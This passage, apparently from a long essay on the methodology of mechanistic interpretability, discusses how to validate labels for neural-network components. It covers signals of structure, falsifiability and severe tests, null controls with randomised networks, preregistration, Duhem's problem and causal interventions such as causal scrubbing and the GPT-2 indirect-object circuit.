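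Olah and Jermyn are equally wary of numbers. They complain that some papers define a metric, say that it corresponds to some interesting property, and then measure it very rigorously without establishing the correspondence. They call this cargo-cult science, the physicist Richard Feynman's term for work that has the outward form of science but lacks something essential. They also cite Anscombe's quartet, four datasets with the same means, standard deviations and correlation that look completely different when plotted. Their own group once tried a new way of training sparse autoencoders that looked promising on summary statistics. They discovered that the statistics were misleading only when they inspected the features.

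The neuron for scientific titles that Gurnee and colleagues found illustrates the problem, because its high F1 score was misleading. Inspection can also mislead. Reading twenty passages and seeing a common theme is a measurement too, and nobody has established that the resulting impression tracks what the component does. Olah and Jermyn admit that it is "exceedingly easy to fool oneself" with qualitative work.

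### Patterns too complex to be noise

Olah and Jermyn propose looking for what they call the signal of structure instead of using a significance test. The signal is a pattern that could not be an artefact of the measurement or have come from some other source, so it must reflect something in the object, even if nobody understands what. A significance test measures how surprising a result would be under a stated null hypothesis. The signal of structure doesn't require anyone to have predicted the pattern, but it has no agreed threshold, so researchers judge by eye whether a pattern is complex enough to count.

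Their examples are Robert Hooke's seventeenth-century drawings of cells, the weights between curve detectors, and DeepDream, which alters a picture to exaggerate whatever a network responds to in it. They argue that such results would be convincing even if someone had cherry-picked them. Hooke would have seen something real in his microscope even if he had first looked at hundreds of dull specimens.

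A pattern found by searching through neurons can show that something is there if the pattern is unlikely enough to appear by chance. If it would appear by chance in one neuron in a thousand, a researcher who searches 10,000 neurons should expect to find about ten examples, enough to fill a page. If the chance is one in a trillion, a search of that size is still very unlikely to find even one by chance. The weights between curve detectors look much more like the second case, since the same arrangement appears in neuron after neuron and rotates with the orientation of the curve.

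How examples are selected matters more when the claim is general. Hooke's drawings could show that cells exist, but not that all living things are made of them, which was closer to Schwann's claim. Similarly, a few striking neurons cannot show that most neurons are understandable. *Zoom In* bases that broader claim on thousands of hours spent studying neurons, which readers cannot easily check. It also describes a polysemantic neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. To find out how common such neurons are, researchers would need to examine a random sample and report the neurons they failed to understand as well as those they understood.

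The signal of structure also doesn't show what the structure is. Olah and Jermyn acknowledge that people could argue over how to interpret the curve weights. In 2020 the group took the pattern to be a family of separate detectors, while Fel and colleagues now see the detectors as reading from one continuous manifold. Both interpretations fit the striking picture. The signal of structure is therefore a reason to think that a good label might exist, but it doesn't by itself establish any of the five claims that a label can make.

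The hardest part of applying the criterion is ruling out other sources of structure. Olah and Jermyn concede this about saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly matter most to a network's output. Some methods produce maps that look highly structured, but most of the structure comes from the original image. They say the maps may still reveal something about the network, but showing this takes a separate argument or experiment. One such experiment is to run the method on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing.

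Observers can also see structure that isn't there, as they did with the canals of Mars. In 1877 the astronomer Giovanni Schiaparelli reported a network of fine lines on the planet. Percival Lowell later mapped hundreds of them and argued that they were irrigation canals. The lines seemed too straight and orderly to be random errors, and other astronomers drew them too. In 1903, Edward Maunder and J. E. Evans reported an experiment in which schoolboys copied pictures of a disc from a distance. Many boys drew straight lines where the original had only small irregular markings, because the eye tends to join up details it can barely see. In 1965, photographs from the Mariner 4 spacecraft showed craters but no network of canals.

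Olah and Jermyn could fairly reply that the canals never met their criterion, since it excludes artefacts. But Lowell thought he had excluded them, and looking harder at the pattern's complexity would only have made him more confident. A test with a disc known to have no canals helped instead. The criterion is therefore only as reliable as the separate work of excluding artefacts.

Researchers who study networks have a great advantage over Lowell because anyone can plot the same weights and get the same picture. The observer is more likely to influence the result when deciding what a set of images has in common. After looking at hundreds of curves, Cammarata began to see afterimages and found it hard to tell whether the faint curves in a photograph were illusions. Tracing the neuron's activity back through the weights helped partly because it didn't rely on his eyesight.

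### Does the field have a paradigm?

Olah and colleagues used the ideas of Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, to explain why interpretability lacked agreed standards. In Kuhn's terms, a mature scientific community has a paradigm: a shared set of concepts, methods and standards for judging work. A community without one struggles to be productive. Olah and colleagues thought interpretability lacked a paradigm, since researchers disagreed about what to study, how to study it and how to evaluate the results. Some wanted benchmarks, as in machine learning, and others wanted user studies. *Zoom In* recommends borrowing from natural science instead, by making claims about a particular network that evidence could refute.

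Lee Sharkey, another interpretability researcher, argues in *Mech interp is not pre paradigmatic* (2025) that the field has had a paradigm all along, inherited from computational neuroscience and connectionism, an older tradition of modelling the mind with networks. The field inherited the idea that networks represent things and can spread a representation over many neurons. It also inherited the practice of finding the stimuli that most excite a neuron, which neuroscientists were using in 1959. Neuroscience and interpretability even count similar findings as results. Neuroscientists reported a neuron that responds to pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston, and interpretability researchers later reported one for Donald Trump.

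Sharkey's best evidence is that interpretability researchers were slow to borrow an idea from neuroscience. Polysemantic neurons caused what he calls a crisis in interpretability, but neuroscientists had been discussing similar neurons under the name "mixed selectivity", perhaps since 1998. If so, researchers had more hypotheses to draw on than Olah and Jermyn suggest, and could have found at least one important one by reading more widely.

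Some readers were not convinced. One with a background in neuroscience replied that several fields shared these ideas between the 1960s and the 1990s, and that every experimental science increases or decreases things to see what happens. Sharkey calls the question subjective and accepts that someone who regards interpretability as part of machine learning could reasonably say it has no paradigm. When another reader asked what researchers should do differently if Sharkey was right, he said he was not sure it mattered much in practice whether the field had a paradigm.

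Olah and colleagues say that their arguments for curve detectors seem to meet the standards of evidence used in neuroscience. But Sharkey says that computational neuroscience has not made a huge amount of progress, so meeting its standards is less reassuring than it sounds. *Mech interp lacks good paradigms* cites a well-known comparison with microprocessors. Engineers understand microprocessors completely, but disabling their parts one at a time, as neuroscientists do with brains, fails to reveal how they work. This worry applies less to the arguments from weights, because neuroscientists find it very hard to measure the strength of connections between biological neurons and cannot easily build a replacement for a circuit to compare with the original.

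Six years after *Zoom In*, Simon and colleagues still describe mechanistic interpretability as "largely a qualitative science" that depends more on human judgement than on simple mathematical laws, and whose researchers share no formal definition of a mechanistic description. The contrast favors the mathematical theory of learning that they are promoting, but they don't mean it as a criticism. They think the field is naturally qualitative because functions that are meaningful to people are hard to express in mathematics. For example, nobody can write down a formula that distinguishes dogs from cats by their pixels.

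Olah and Jermyn would not find this surprising or embarrassing. By their account, many decades passed between the discovery of cells and the counting of white blood cells in cancer research. The comparison is a good reason to be patient with the field, but it isn't evidence that any particular label is correct.

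## Try to refute it: falsifiable claims, severe tests and null controls

None of the seven arguments for curve detectors involved disabling the neurons to see whether the network got worse at recognising round objects. Later in 2020, Leavitt and Morcos gave almost exactly that experiment as a model of how the field should work. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, they criticised the field for relying too heavily on pictures and intuitions that nobody had tried to prove wrong.

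They illustrate the alternative by improving a bad hypothesis in stages. The first version says that "feature-selective neurons are the foundation" of how networks function, but nobody can say what would count against it. The second predicts that if selectivity is important, we will find feature-selective neurons. This is testable, but some such neurons might turn up by chance, and finding them doesn't show that the network needs them. The third predicts that ablating them will lower the network's accuracy. The last predicts that ablating neurons selective for curves will lower accuracy on round objects in proportion to how selective each neuron is. It also includes a rival hypothesis: if the network relies on directions spread over many neurons, ablating such a direction should do more damage than ablating single neurons. Each version rules out more possible results than the one before,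 as Popper wanted hypotheses to do.

They object that a striking picture makes people feel they understand a network whether or not it represents the network faithfully. In an example they borrow from the researcher Ferenc Huszár, a neuron responds to images of random static, but a procedure that searches for the neuron's ideal image may return a plain grey square. This is because the most probable image under a model of random noise is the average one, although almost no actual sample looks like the average.

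Leavitt and Morcos also had evidence that class selectivity can matter less than it seems. A neuron is class-selective if it responds much more to some classes of image than to others. An earlier study by Morcos and others found that networks with more selective neurons generalised no better, and sometimes worse. Leavitt and Morcos then trained networks with a penalty for selectivity, and these performed about as well as ordinary ones or slightly better. This is good evidence against treating selectivity as a sign of importance, but it has little bearing on curve detectors, since a neuron can detect curves without favouring any class of object.

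Leavitt and Morcos are also a little harsh when they list *Zoom In* among the works that base their claims solely on visualisation or other qualitative properties. The test with artificial drawings mostly involved looking at responses, but it could have shown that the label was wrong if 3b:379 had responded to angles as strongly as to curves. The two groups disagree less than they seem to. Leavitt and Morcos call intuition "an indispensable first step", and the curve researchers wanted their claims to be falsifiable. They differ mainly over how much testing an idea needs before researchers assert it.

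Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, restate the case with a practical purpose. They want to use interpretability to evaluate models, for example by detecting when a model gets the right answer for a bad reason. For this, they say, its claims must be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They rate four families of methods against these standards:

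| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention | No | No | No |
| Probing | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

Concept bottleneck models are trained to predict concepts chosen by experts and to base their answers on them. The attention row refers to explanations based on which words a model's attention heads weight most. Sparse autoencoders fail on reproducibility because the features they find depend on their training text. Lee and colleagues cite a feature for refusing requests that was found in chat-formatted text but did not carry over to ordinary web text.

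No family of methods meets all three standards, but the ratings are the group's own judgements and come without a scoring rule. Rating methods for falsifiability is also odd, because falsifiability is a property of claims. Someone using a probe can claim that a unit "is involved in" French, which almost nothing would refute, but they can also claim that it never activates on Spanish, which could be refuted with a single sentence. Probing gets a "yes" for reproducibility, but that establishes little by itself, because a probe can reproducibly find things in a network that has learned nothing.

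### How hard was the test?

A falsifiable claim may have passed only easy tests. Deborah Mayo's notion of severity is meant to capture the difference. On her account, a hypothesis has passed a severe test if the result agrees with it and the test would very probably have given a result that agreed less well if the hypothesis were false. For a test with a simple pass mark, its severity against a particular rival is

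severity = 1 − Pr(pass | the rival is true).

One rival to the label "French text" is that the unit tracks Romance languages in general. A researcher reads the twenty passages that most activate the unit and finds that all are in French. If the collection of text contains much more French than Spanish or Italian, this might happen with probability 0.9 (a figure invented for illustration) even if the rival is true. The severity of the test is then 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, because the label would probably have passed even if the rival were true.

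Now suppose the researcher collects fifty pairs of passages with the same content, one in French and one in Spanish. The label passes if the unit is more active on the French passage in at least 34 pairs. If the unit tracks Romance languages and responds equally to French and Spanish, each pair is like a coin toss. The chance of 34 or more is then about 0.008, so the test's severity against this rival is about 0.99. The second test is better because the rival would very probably have failed it. Using fifty examples instead of twenty is only part of the reason, since reading fifty top passages from the same collection would have helped much less.

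The pairs are still a severe test for only one way the label could be wrong. A unit that responds to both languages, but slightly more to French, would easily pass. To exclude it, the researcher would have to require that the unit not respond to Spanish at all. Even then, a unit that represents "the next word should be French" would pass. A test therefore has no overall severity against every possible error, unless someone can put an upper limit on how often the label would pass under all the ways it could be false. Olah and Jermyn's worry about unknown alternatives applies here too.

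Unlike Popper, Mayo thinks that passing a severe test is good evidence that a particular error is absent, and therefore a reason to rely on the claim. So she can answer Salmon's engineer, who needs a reason to use the formula that has passed its tests. But severity isn't the probability that the hypothesis is true. If a researcher runs the fifty pairs on 10,000 units that can't distinguish French from Spanish, about a hundred will pass by chance.

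The usual remedy is to raise the pass mark as the number of tests grows. Dividing 0.01 by 10,000 gives a permitted false-pass rate of one in a million for each unit, which raises the mark from 34 pairs to 42. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a survey by statisticians, lists methods for this correction among the contributions their field could make to interpretability, where researchers may screen thousands of neurons at a time. The correction works only if researchers count every unit they tried, including those they looked at briefly and rejected.

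### The salmon and the untrained network

To judge how severe a test is, researchers need to estimate how often a false hypothesis would pass it. Nobody can calculate this rate for most interpretability methods, but researchers can measure it by running the method on null controls, which are cases known to lack the property in question.

An early example in machine learning involved saliency maps, which highlight parts of an image. As Leavitt and Morcos recount, Julius Adebayo and colleagues (2018) replaced networks' trained weights with random ones and made the maps again. Many of the methods produced nearly identical maps. The maps also changed little for networks trained on shuffled labels, and they often resembled the output of a simple edge detector, which involves no trained network. These methods tend to highlight mostly edges, which people also find important, so a map could look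 sensible while revealing almost nothing about the network. Olah and Jermyn conceded that such maps need a separate experiment of this kind.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 neuroscience experiment. Researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. Using the standard analyses of the time, they found parts of its brain whose activity appeared to predict the emotional content. They had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some were bound to match by chance.

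The paper's version of the salmon is BERT with random weights. The researchers fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and looked for patterns in its activations that correlated with whether a review was positive. Many did at p < 0.05, without correction for multiple comparisons. A probe also classified the reviews with better than chance accuracy. The researchers left out the correction on purpose and do not expect the individual correlations to survive one, so those false positives are easy to catch.

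The probe is a harder case because its success may not be luck. A random network still gives different activations for "wonderful" and "awful", since its layers scramble the input without erasing all the differences in it. The probe can then learn which activations go with good reviews, so comparing its accuracy with a coin toss won't reveal the problem.

The paper therefore proposes comparing the trained network with random ones. A researcher picks a score, such as the probe's accuracy, and computes it for the trained network. The researcher then randomises the weights B times, repeats the whole analysis each time, and counts the number k of random networks that score at least as well. The p-value is

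p = (1 + k)/(B + 1).

With 100 random networks, the smallest possible value is 1/101, or about 0.0099. Twenty are enough to get below 0.05.

In the paper's main trial, probes for sentiment on the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer. But they did not do significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 randomised copies of the network, although the gap widened in later layers. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers of the trained network did significantly better than the randomised copies. A third trial tested whether probes could predict the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160m. A probe could explain about 45 per cent of the variation in location from the model's token embeddings, the numbers that stand for each word before any layer has processed it. This fell to about 38 per cent after the embeddings had passed through randomised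 layers. The trained model's last layers did clearly better than the randomised ones, so the trial did not refute the claim that training adds some representation of geography.

Sentiment is decodable from a random BERT, so the second of the five claims in a label is true of it. The comparison removes support for the inference that training put the information there or that the network computes it. It doesn't refute that inference, because a result that isn't significant doesn't show that the trained network is no better. The choice of control also matters, because randomising every weight tests whether training contributed anything, while randomising one block of layers tests whether that block did.

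The paper calls removing such artefacts "a low bar", partly because several explanations may still fit the evidence equally well after this test. It also exempts exploratory work, which is meant to generate hypotheses. That exemption allows most of what Olah and Jermyn defend.

### Random networks with readable features

Sparse autoencoders are a more worrying case because researchers often judge them by whether their features make sense to a reader. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models and on randomised versions of the same models. To score the features automatically, they had a language model describe each one from examples of text that activated it. A model then used the description to distinguish words correctly marked as activating the feature from words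 marked incorrectly.

In the largest model, with 6.9 billion weights, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. In a further control that gave each word fresh random numbers every time it appeared, the scores fell to about chance. So the scoring detects something that can be present without training. The features of a random network tend to respond to one word or a few, and a description such as "active on the word *Tuesday*" is easy to write and check.

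Heap and colleagues did distinguish trained networks from random ones when they measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words. The spread grew in later layers of trained networks, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract things, but not in random networks. They say their result shows only that a high average score is insufficient evidence of success, not that autoencoders fail on trained networks. The gap in scores between trained and random networks was wider in small models, and Heap and colleagues cite other work in which autoencoders trained on chess games recovered considerably more from trained networks than from random ones.

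One can also randomise parts of the autoencoder instead of the network. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) fixed some of the autoencoder's parts at random values and trained the rest on the openly available language models Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. If the usual scores measured whether an autoencoder had found the model's real features, these partly random autoencoders should have done much worse than ordinary ones. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 for how well their features could be described, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for targeted edits to what the model says.

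Some versions were less handicapped than the word "random" suggests. One let training move each direction away from its random starting point as long as the cosine similarity between the two stayed at or above 0.8. At that limit, 36 per cent of the direction's squared length (1 − 0.8²) is perpendicular to its starting direction, so training could still change it considerably. That version shows, surprisingly, that good scores are possible without moving far from a random start, but it doesn't show that they are possible without learning. The results for the versions with fully fixed parts are more direct evidence on whether learning is needed.

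Both studies weaken the evidence for labels more than they show that the labels are wrong. Someone who accepted a "French" label for a feature because of its high description score should now check how many features in a random network score as high. There is less reason to doubt the label if they accepted it because the feature did not activate on fifty Spanish passages.

### Rejecting every null is not enough

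*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) uses three rates to assess whether we can believe the claims that pass a test, even when the test rejects every empty case. The null acceptance rate is the share of known empty cases that pass. The positive acceptance rate is the share of known genuine cases that pass. The consequence agreement rate is the share of passing candidates that also pass a separate test of what the claim implies.

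The paper opens with an example from physics. Scientists often want to describe a complicated system with a few variables, and a standard requirement is that the variables' current values predict their future values. A description that assigns the number zero to every state of the system does this perfectly, and it met the requirement on 124 of 129 chaotic systems. Collecting more data wouldn't help, because the prediction is never wrong. The description fails immediately if we also check whether it preserves anything we wanted to know about the system.

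The paper's language-model test used sparse autoencoders trained at two layers of each of two small Pythia models. It labelled each feature with the next word that was most over-represented where the feature was active, and accepted the label if that word was more than four times as common there as usual. The test also included four kinds of empty feature, such as random directions and scrambled copies, at each of the four layers. All 16 of these controls failed, so the null acceptance rate was zero.

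With zero passes out of 16, the test's false acceptance rate could still be high. If the 16 were independent draws from a population of empty features, the test could accept as much as 17 per cent of that population and still pass none of the 16 one time in twenty. The paper also acknowledges that its controls were limited. Even the noisy copies of real features had lost most of the over-representation that the test detects, so they were fairly easy to reject.

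From the features that passed, the researchers took the 150 with the strongest over-representation in each setting. They then removed each one's contribution from the model and tested the effect on text that had played no part in the labelling. If a feature labelled with a word contributes to predicting that word, removing it should raise the loss more where that word comes next than elsewhere. They had enough data to compare 405 features with controls that were about as active but had other labels. The prediction held for 45 per cent of the 405 features and 0.5 per cent of the controls.

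The over-representation test picks out features with the predicted effect about ninety times as often as matching on activity alone does. But more than half of the features that passed the test lacked the effect, even though they were the strongest candidates. The "concepts" are also single next words, which are among the simplest labels anyone would want to give, and there is no obvious reason to expect a more complex label such as "deception" to do better.

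### Writing the criterion down first

A researcher who sets the threshold after seeing the results can nearly always find one that the hypothesis passes. Preregistration prevents this because the researcher records the hypothesis, the test and the threshold before collecting the data. It also helps with Whewell's and Mill's dispute over prediction, because readers can distinguish what the researcher predicted from what they fitted afterwards.

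*A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* (Bugaud, ICML 2026) gives an unusually thorough example. It studies Elman networks, a simple early design that reads a sequence one item at a time, and the mechanism concerns dimensions of their internal state that do not vary with the input. Bugaud's procedure is to predict something from the mechanism and check it blind on new networks, then intervene on the mechanism with suitable controls, and finally test whether the claim still holds under different conditions without retuning anything.

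Bugaud considered 15 hypotheses, and 13 failed against thresholds set in advance. For the mechanism that survived, a prediction on 300 newly trained networks had 97.8 per cent precision and 92 per cent recall. Altering the weights broke the mechanism in all 393 attempts.

The reported failures make the successes more credible because they show how many hypotheses were tested. If 15 false hypotheses each have an independent 5 per cent chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or about 54 per cent. If we saw only the one that passed, we wouldn't know about the other 14. Luck of this kind can't explain a result as strong as Bugaud's, but many findings in interpretability are much weaker, and most are published without a count of the other hypotheses tested.

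Few claims about large models can be tested this way. Bugaud could train 300 new networks because they were small and the claim was about networks of that type in general. Someone who thinks that a particular unit in a commercial model tracks deception has only that model to test. They can still preregister predictions about new prompts or the effect of ablation, but not about newly trained networks.

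Researchers can also decide beforehand when to stop testing. Asiaee (2026, *Certified Interventional Fidelity*) points out that they usually report the result of an intervention as a single number, even though they may have watched the results come in or steered the evaluation towards suspected failures. If someone checks a standard test at five evenly spaced points and stops as soon as it reaches the 5 per cent level, the chance of a false positive rises to about 14 per cent.

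Preregistering a threshold shows that nobody changed it after seeing the results, but the threshold can still be too easy to meet. A reader has to check separately whether a false hypothesis would have failed.

### When the prediction fails

Everything so far assumes that a failed test counts against the hypothesis. The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that, strictly, it counts only against the hypothesis combined with assumptions about the instruments and the conditions, because the hypothesis alone implies nothing about an experiment. If the hypothesis H and the assumptions A₁, A₂ and so on together imply a result that doesn't occur, at least one of them is false, but we can't deduce which.

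The hypothesis "this unit helps the network process French" seems to predict that ablating the unit, by setting it to zero, will raise the loss on French. But that prediction depends on the assumptions that no later component makes up for the damage, that the ablation doesn't disturb the network in some unrelated way, and that there was enough French text to reveal a small effect. If the loss doesn't rise, anyone attached to the hypothesis can blame one of these assumptions, and may be right.

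In *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient*, more than half of the labelled features failed the ablation test, which could mean that their labels were wrong or that the test was insensitive. To find out which, the authors used the model's gradients to construct directions that ought to affect the prediction of a given word, and ablated those as positive controls. The test detected 90 per cent of them in the two settings from the smaller model. In the two from the larger model, ablating these directions often had the wrong relative effect, so the test had not been shown to work there.

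If we keep only the settings where it did work, 40 per cent of the labelled features had the predicted effect and none of the matched controls did. The conclusion barely changes, and a faulty instrument is now a much less plausible explanation for the labels that failed. This kind of check is the best practical reply to Duhem, and Mayo similarly recommends testing the assumptions separately, using cases that don't depend on the hypothesis. Some doubt remains, because activating features where they were normally silent, instead of removing them, produced the predicted effect for 65 per cent of features. Some of the labels that failed the first test were therefore right about something that it could not detect.

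Imre Lakatos accepted that scientists often protect a hypothesis by changing an assumption, and thought they should be allowed to. In the nineteenth century, Uranus strayed from the path that astronomers had calculated from Newton's theory. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. In 1846 Johann Galle found Neptune within about a degree of where Le Verrier had said it would be. Mercury's orbit also differed from the calculations, and Le Verrier later proposed another planet, Vulcan, to explain it. Nobody found Vulcan, and Einstein eventually explained the orbit by replacing Newton's theory.

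For Lakatos, a rescue is legitimate if it predicts something new, and it succeeds if some of the new predictions turn out to be true. It is a sign that a research programme is degenerating if its changes only explain away each failure after it happens. Vulcan was a reasonable proposal by this standard because astronomers could look for it, but it became a bad one after repeated searches failed to find it.

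*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026), a small study, contains one rescue of each kind. It set out to explain every part of a tiny transformer trained on sequences of brackets, with four numerical thresholds fixed before the analysis. The network's behaviour missed the first threshold by 1.74 times the permitted error, and McCann reports it as a miss. Another threshold required a correlation above 0.99 between the predicted and measured effects of changing each component. McCann first predicted the effects with attribution patching, a shortcut that estimates an effect from the gradient, and the correlation was negative in three of five networks.

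McCann attributed the failure to the shortcut, which was reasonable because gradients are small and noisy once training has finished, and the shortcut did just as badly on a Pythia model. The replacement method adds up the gradient along a path between the component's average activity and its actual activity. The correlation rose above 0.9995, but this sum is mathematically identical to the measured effect, apart from rounding. The test therefore had zero severity, because the prediction would have passed whatever the component did. McCann points this out and tells readers not to count the pass as evidence about the mechanism.

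The second rescue was better because it produced the kind of new success Lakatos asked for. McCann's account of one network predicted the effects in separately trained networks poorly, with correlations between 0.52 and 0.69. McCann suggested that the networks compute the same function in rotated coordinate systems. If so, a sparse autoencoder trained on one network should work on another after a suitable rotation. The autoencoder did worse than guessing the average activation until the rotation was applied, and then did almost as well as on its own network. The same was true of nine Pythia-70m models. This evidence comes from one author and small models, and it supports the claim about rotation more than any claim about what a component does, since two networks can share a mechanism that a researcher has mislabelled in both.

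Paul Feyerabend objected that Lakatos's rule sets no time limit. A rescue that has predicted nothing new so far may still predict something new next year. Individual projects can set their own limits. *Causal Structure is Inducible but Functionally Decoupled* (2026) specified beforehand what would happen if one of its criteria failed. The authors would suspend the claim, run a fixed set of diagnostic checks, and revise what they were measuring only if the checks justified it, with new thresholds fixed before they saw the new data. They used this procedure once, when a check on their own analysis failed, and counted another missed criterion as a failure. An earlier version of their analysis had leaked information and produced significant results where there was no effect, so they now require controls the model wasn't trained for to come out null before they interpret anything else.

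## Intervene: causal experiments as the standard of proof

In *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient*, more than half of the feature labels that had passed a correlation test failed an ablation test. Results like this lead many researchers to think that correlations can suggest what a component does, but only interventions can establish it. On this view, we should accept a claim about a component once an experiment shows that changing the component changes the network's output as the claim predicts.

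Neural networks suit this standard better than almost anything else scientists study, because a researcher can run a network twice on the same sentence and change one number between the runs. If everything else stays fixed, that change must have caused any difference in the output. Medical trials have to compare groups of different people, because a doctor cannot both give a patient a drug and withhold it at the same time. As Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* observes, we already know how every number in a network depends on the others. We lack a description in human terms that gets these dependencies right.

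Interventions also test what most functional claims assert, which is that a part of the network has a causal role. The claim that a network uses a unit when it processes French is one example. The philosopher James Woodward holds that X causes Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y, and no number of correlations can establish that on their own. Researchers also don't need a known correct answer to run the test. They derive a prediction from the claim, run the altered network and compare its output with the prediction.

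### Swapping a number from one sum into another

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) sets out a general theory of when a simple algorithm correctly summarizes the causes at work in a network. The theory's basic experiment is the interchange intervention, which is activation patching with an explicit algorithm added to predict the patched network's output.

Stanford AI Lab illustrates it with a small network that adds three numbers without error. Many algorithms would do this. Suppose a researcher thinks that the network first adds the first two numbers, giving an intermediate sum S, and then adds the third. The researcher also thinks that a hidden unit called L3 stores S. The experiment has four steps:

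1. Run the network on [1, 3, 5]. It outputs 9, and L3 should be storing 4.
2. Run it on [4, 5, 6]. It outputs 15, and L3 should be storing 9. Record L3's activation.
3. Run it on [1, 3, 5] again, but overwrite L3 with the recorded activation.
4. Check whether the output is 14, which is the borrowed 9 plus the original 5.

The prediction is risky because 14 is the right answer to neither sum. If L3 stored the total, the output would be 15. If the network ignored L3, it would still be 9, and if L3 stored only the second number, it would be 11. One success might still be luck, or might hold only for small numbers, so the researcher repeats the swap with many pairs of inputs. The hypothesis is right about L3 if, for every base input b and source input s,

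N(b, with L3 set to its value on s) = H(b, with S set to its value on s),

where N is the network's output and H is the algorithm's. The share of tested pairs for which this holds is the interchange intervention accuracy. A network can add perfectly and still score badly, which would mean that it adds in some other way.

Large networks often spread a variable over many neurons, so swapping single neurons would miss it. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search, which trains a rotation of activation space to find a direction along which swapping activations has the predicted effect. Researchers have to limit how flexible this search is, because *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, an unrestricted mapping can match any network to any algorithm.

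### Scrambling whatever should not matter

In the addition example, the researcher predicts how a swap will change the output. *Causal Scrubbing* (Redwood Research, 2022) describes a method that makes many swaps at once. If the hypothesis is right, these swaps should not change the network's performance.

Suppose a network takes three numbers and outputs whether either of the first two is greater than 3. We hypothesize that component A represents whether the first number is greater than 3, B does the same for the second, D combines the two results, and C is irrelevant. If this is right, then on the input (5, 6, 7) we should be able to replace A's activation with its activation on (8, 0, 4) without changing the output, because 5 and 8 are both greater than 3. We should also be able to replace B's activation with its activation on any input whose second number is greater than 3, and C's with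 its activation on any input.

Causal scrubbing works backwards from the output and makes every replacement that the hypothesis permits. For each component that is supposed to matter, it draws a random input on which the component should have the same meaning, and then does the same for whatever feeds into that component. It repeats this over many samples and compares the average loss with the original:

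performance recovered = (L_shuffled − L_scrubbed) / (L_shuffled − L_model),

where L_model is the network's normal loss and L_shuffled is its loss when someone has shuffled the correct answers.

Redwood Research tried this on a small transformer that checks whether brackets balance. Their account of three important heads recovered 88 per cent of performance when it included details of what two of the heads read, and 84 per cent when it included details of the third instead. With both sets of details, it recovered 72 per cent. In another small model, a simple account of the induction circuit recovered only 35 per cent, and a more complicated one recovered 86 per cent.

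A preserved score means that, on this dataset, the network does about as well without any of the information that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant. This is strong evidence that the hypothesis includes everything important to the network's performance, but weaker evidence that it correctly labels what the parts represent. If two properties always occur together in the data, such as "this text is French" and "the next word should be French", they permit the same replacements, so scrubbing cannot distinguish them. A hypothesis on which every detail matters permits no replacements and scores 100 per cent while explaining nothing. A high score is therefore impressive only if the hypothesis treats a lot of information as irrelevant.

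Even a specific hypothesis can score too well. Some components suppress the network's main mechanism in cases where it doesn't apply. If the test data contain only cases where it does apply, a hypothesis that leaves out those components gets a better score. Intermediate scores are even harder to interpret. One of the researchers who developed the scoring method later admitted not knowing whether 50 per cent meant that an explanation was basically wrong or mostly right with some minor factors missing. The scores seem most useful for comparing two hypotheses about the same behaviour on the same data, as with the two accounts of induction.

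### How GPT-2 small picks a name

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known attempt to establish a whole circuit by intervention. It examines how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John handed a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". The task is called indirect object identification because Mary is the indirect object of the sentence.

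They measured the logit difference, the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John". It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1, and the model gave the right name the higher score 99.3 per cent of the time.

Wang and colleagues proposed that the model finds the names, discards the one that appears twice and outputs the other. They attributed this to 26 heads in seven classes:

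| Heads | Proposed role |
|---|---|
| Previous-token | Record, at the word after "John", that "John" came before it |
| Duplicate-token | At the second "John", signal that the name has appeared already |
| Induction | Produce the same signal by another route, using the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" (S is for subject) |
| Name mover | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
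| Negative name mover | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | Copy "Mary" if the name movers are missing |

They traced the circuit backwards from the output with path patching, which changes what one component passes directly to another and leaves its other connections alone. They took the replacement activations from similar sentences with three unrelated names, none of them repeated. They also tested the roles separately. From the weights, they calculated that if a name mover attended fully to a name, that name would be among its top five outputs more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

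Their test of the signal to the S-inhibition heads shows how an intervention can separate two labels. The duplicate-token and induction heads could be passing on which name is repeated or where the repeated name first appeared. Patching in activity from sentences with altered positions had at least 88 per cent of the effect of patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. Patching in activity from sentences with a different name in the same position had less than 8 per cent of that effect, so the signal is mostly about position.

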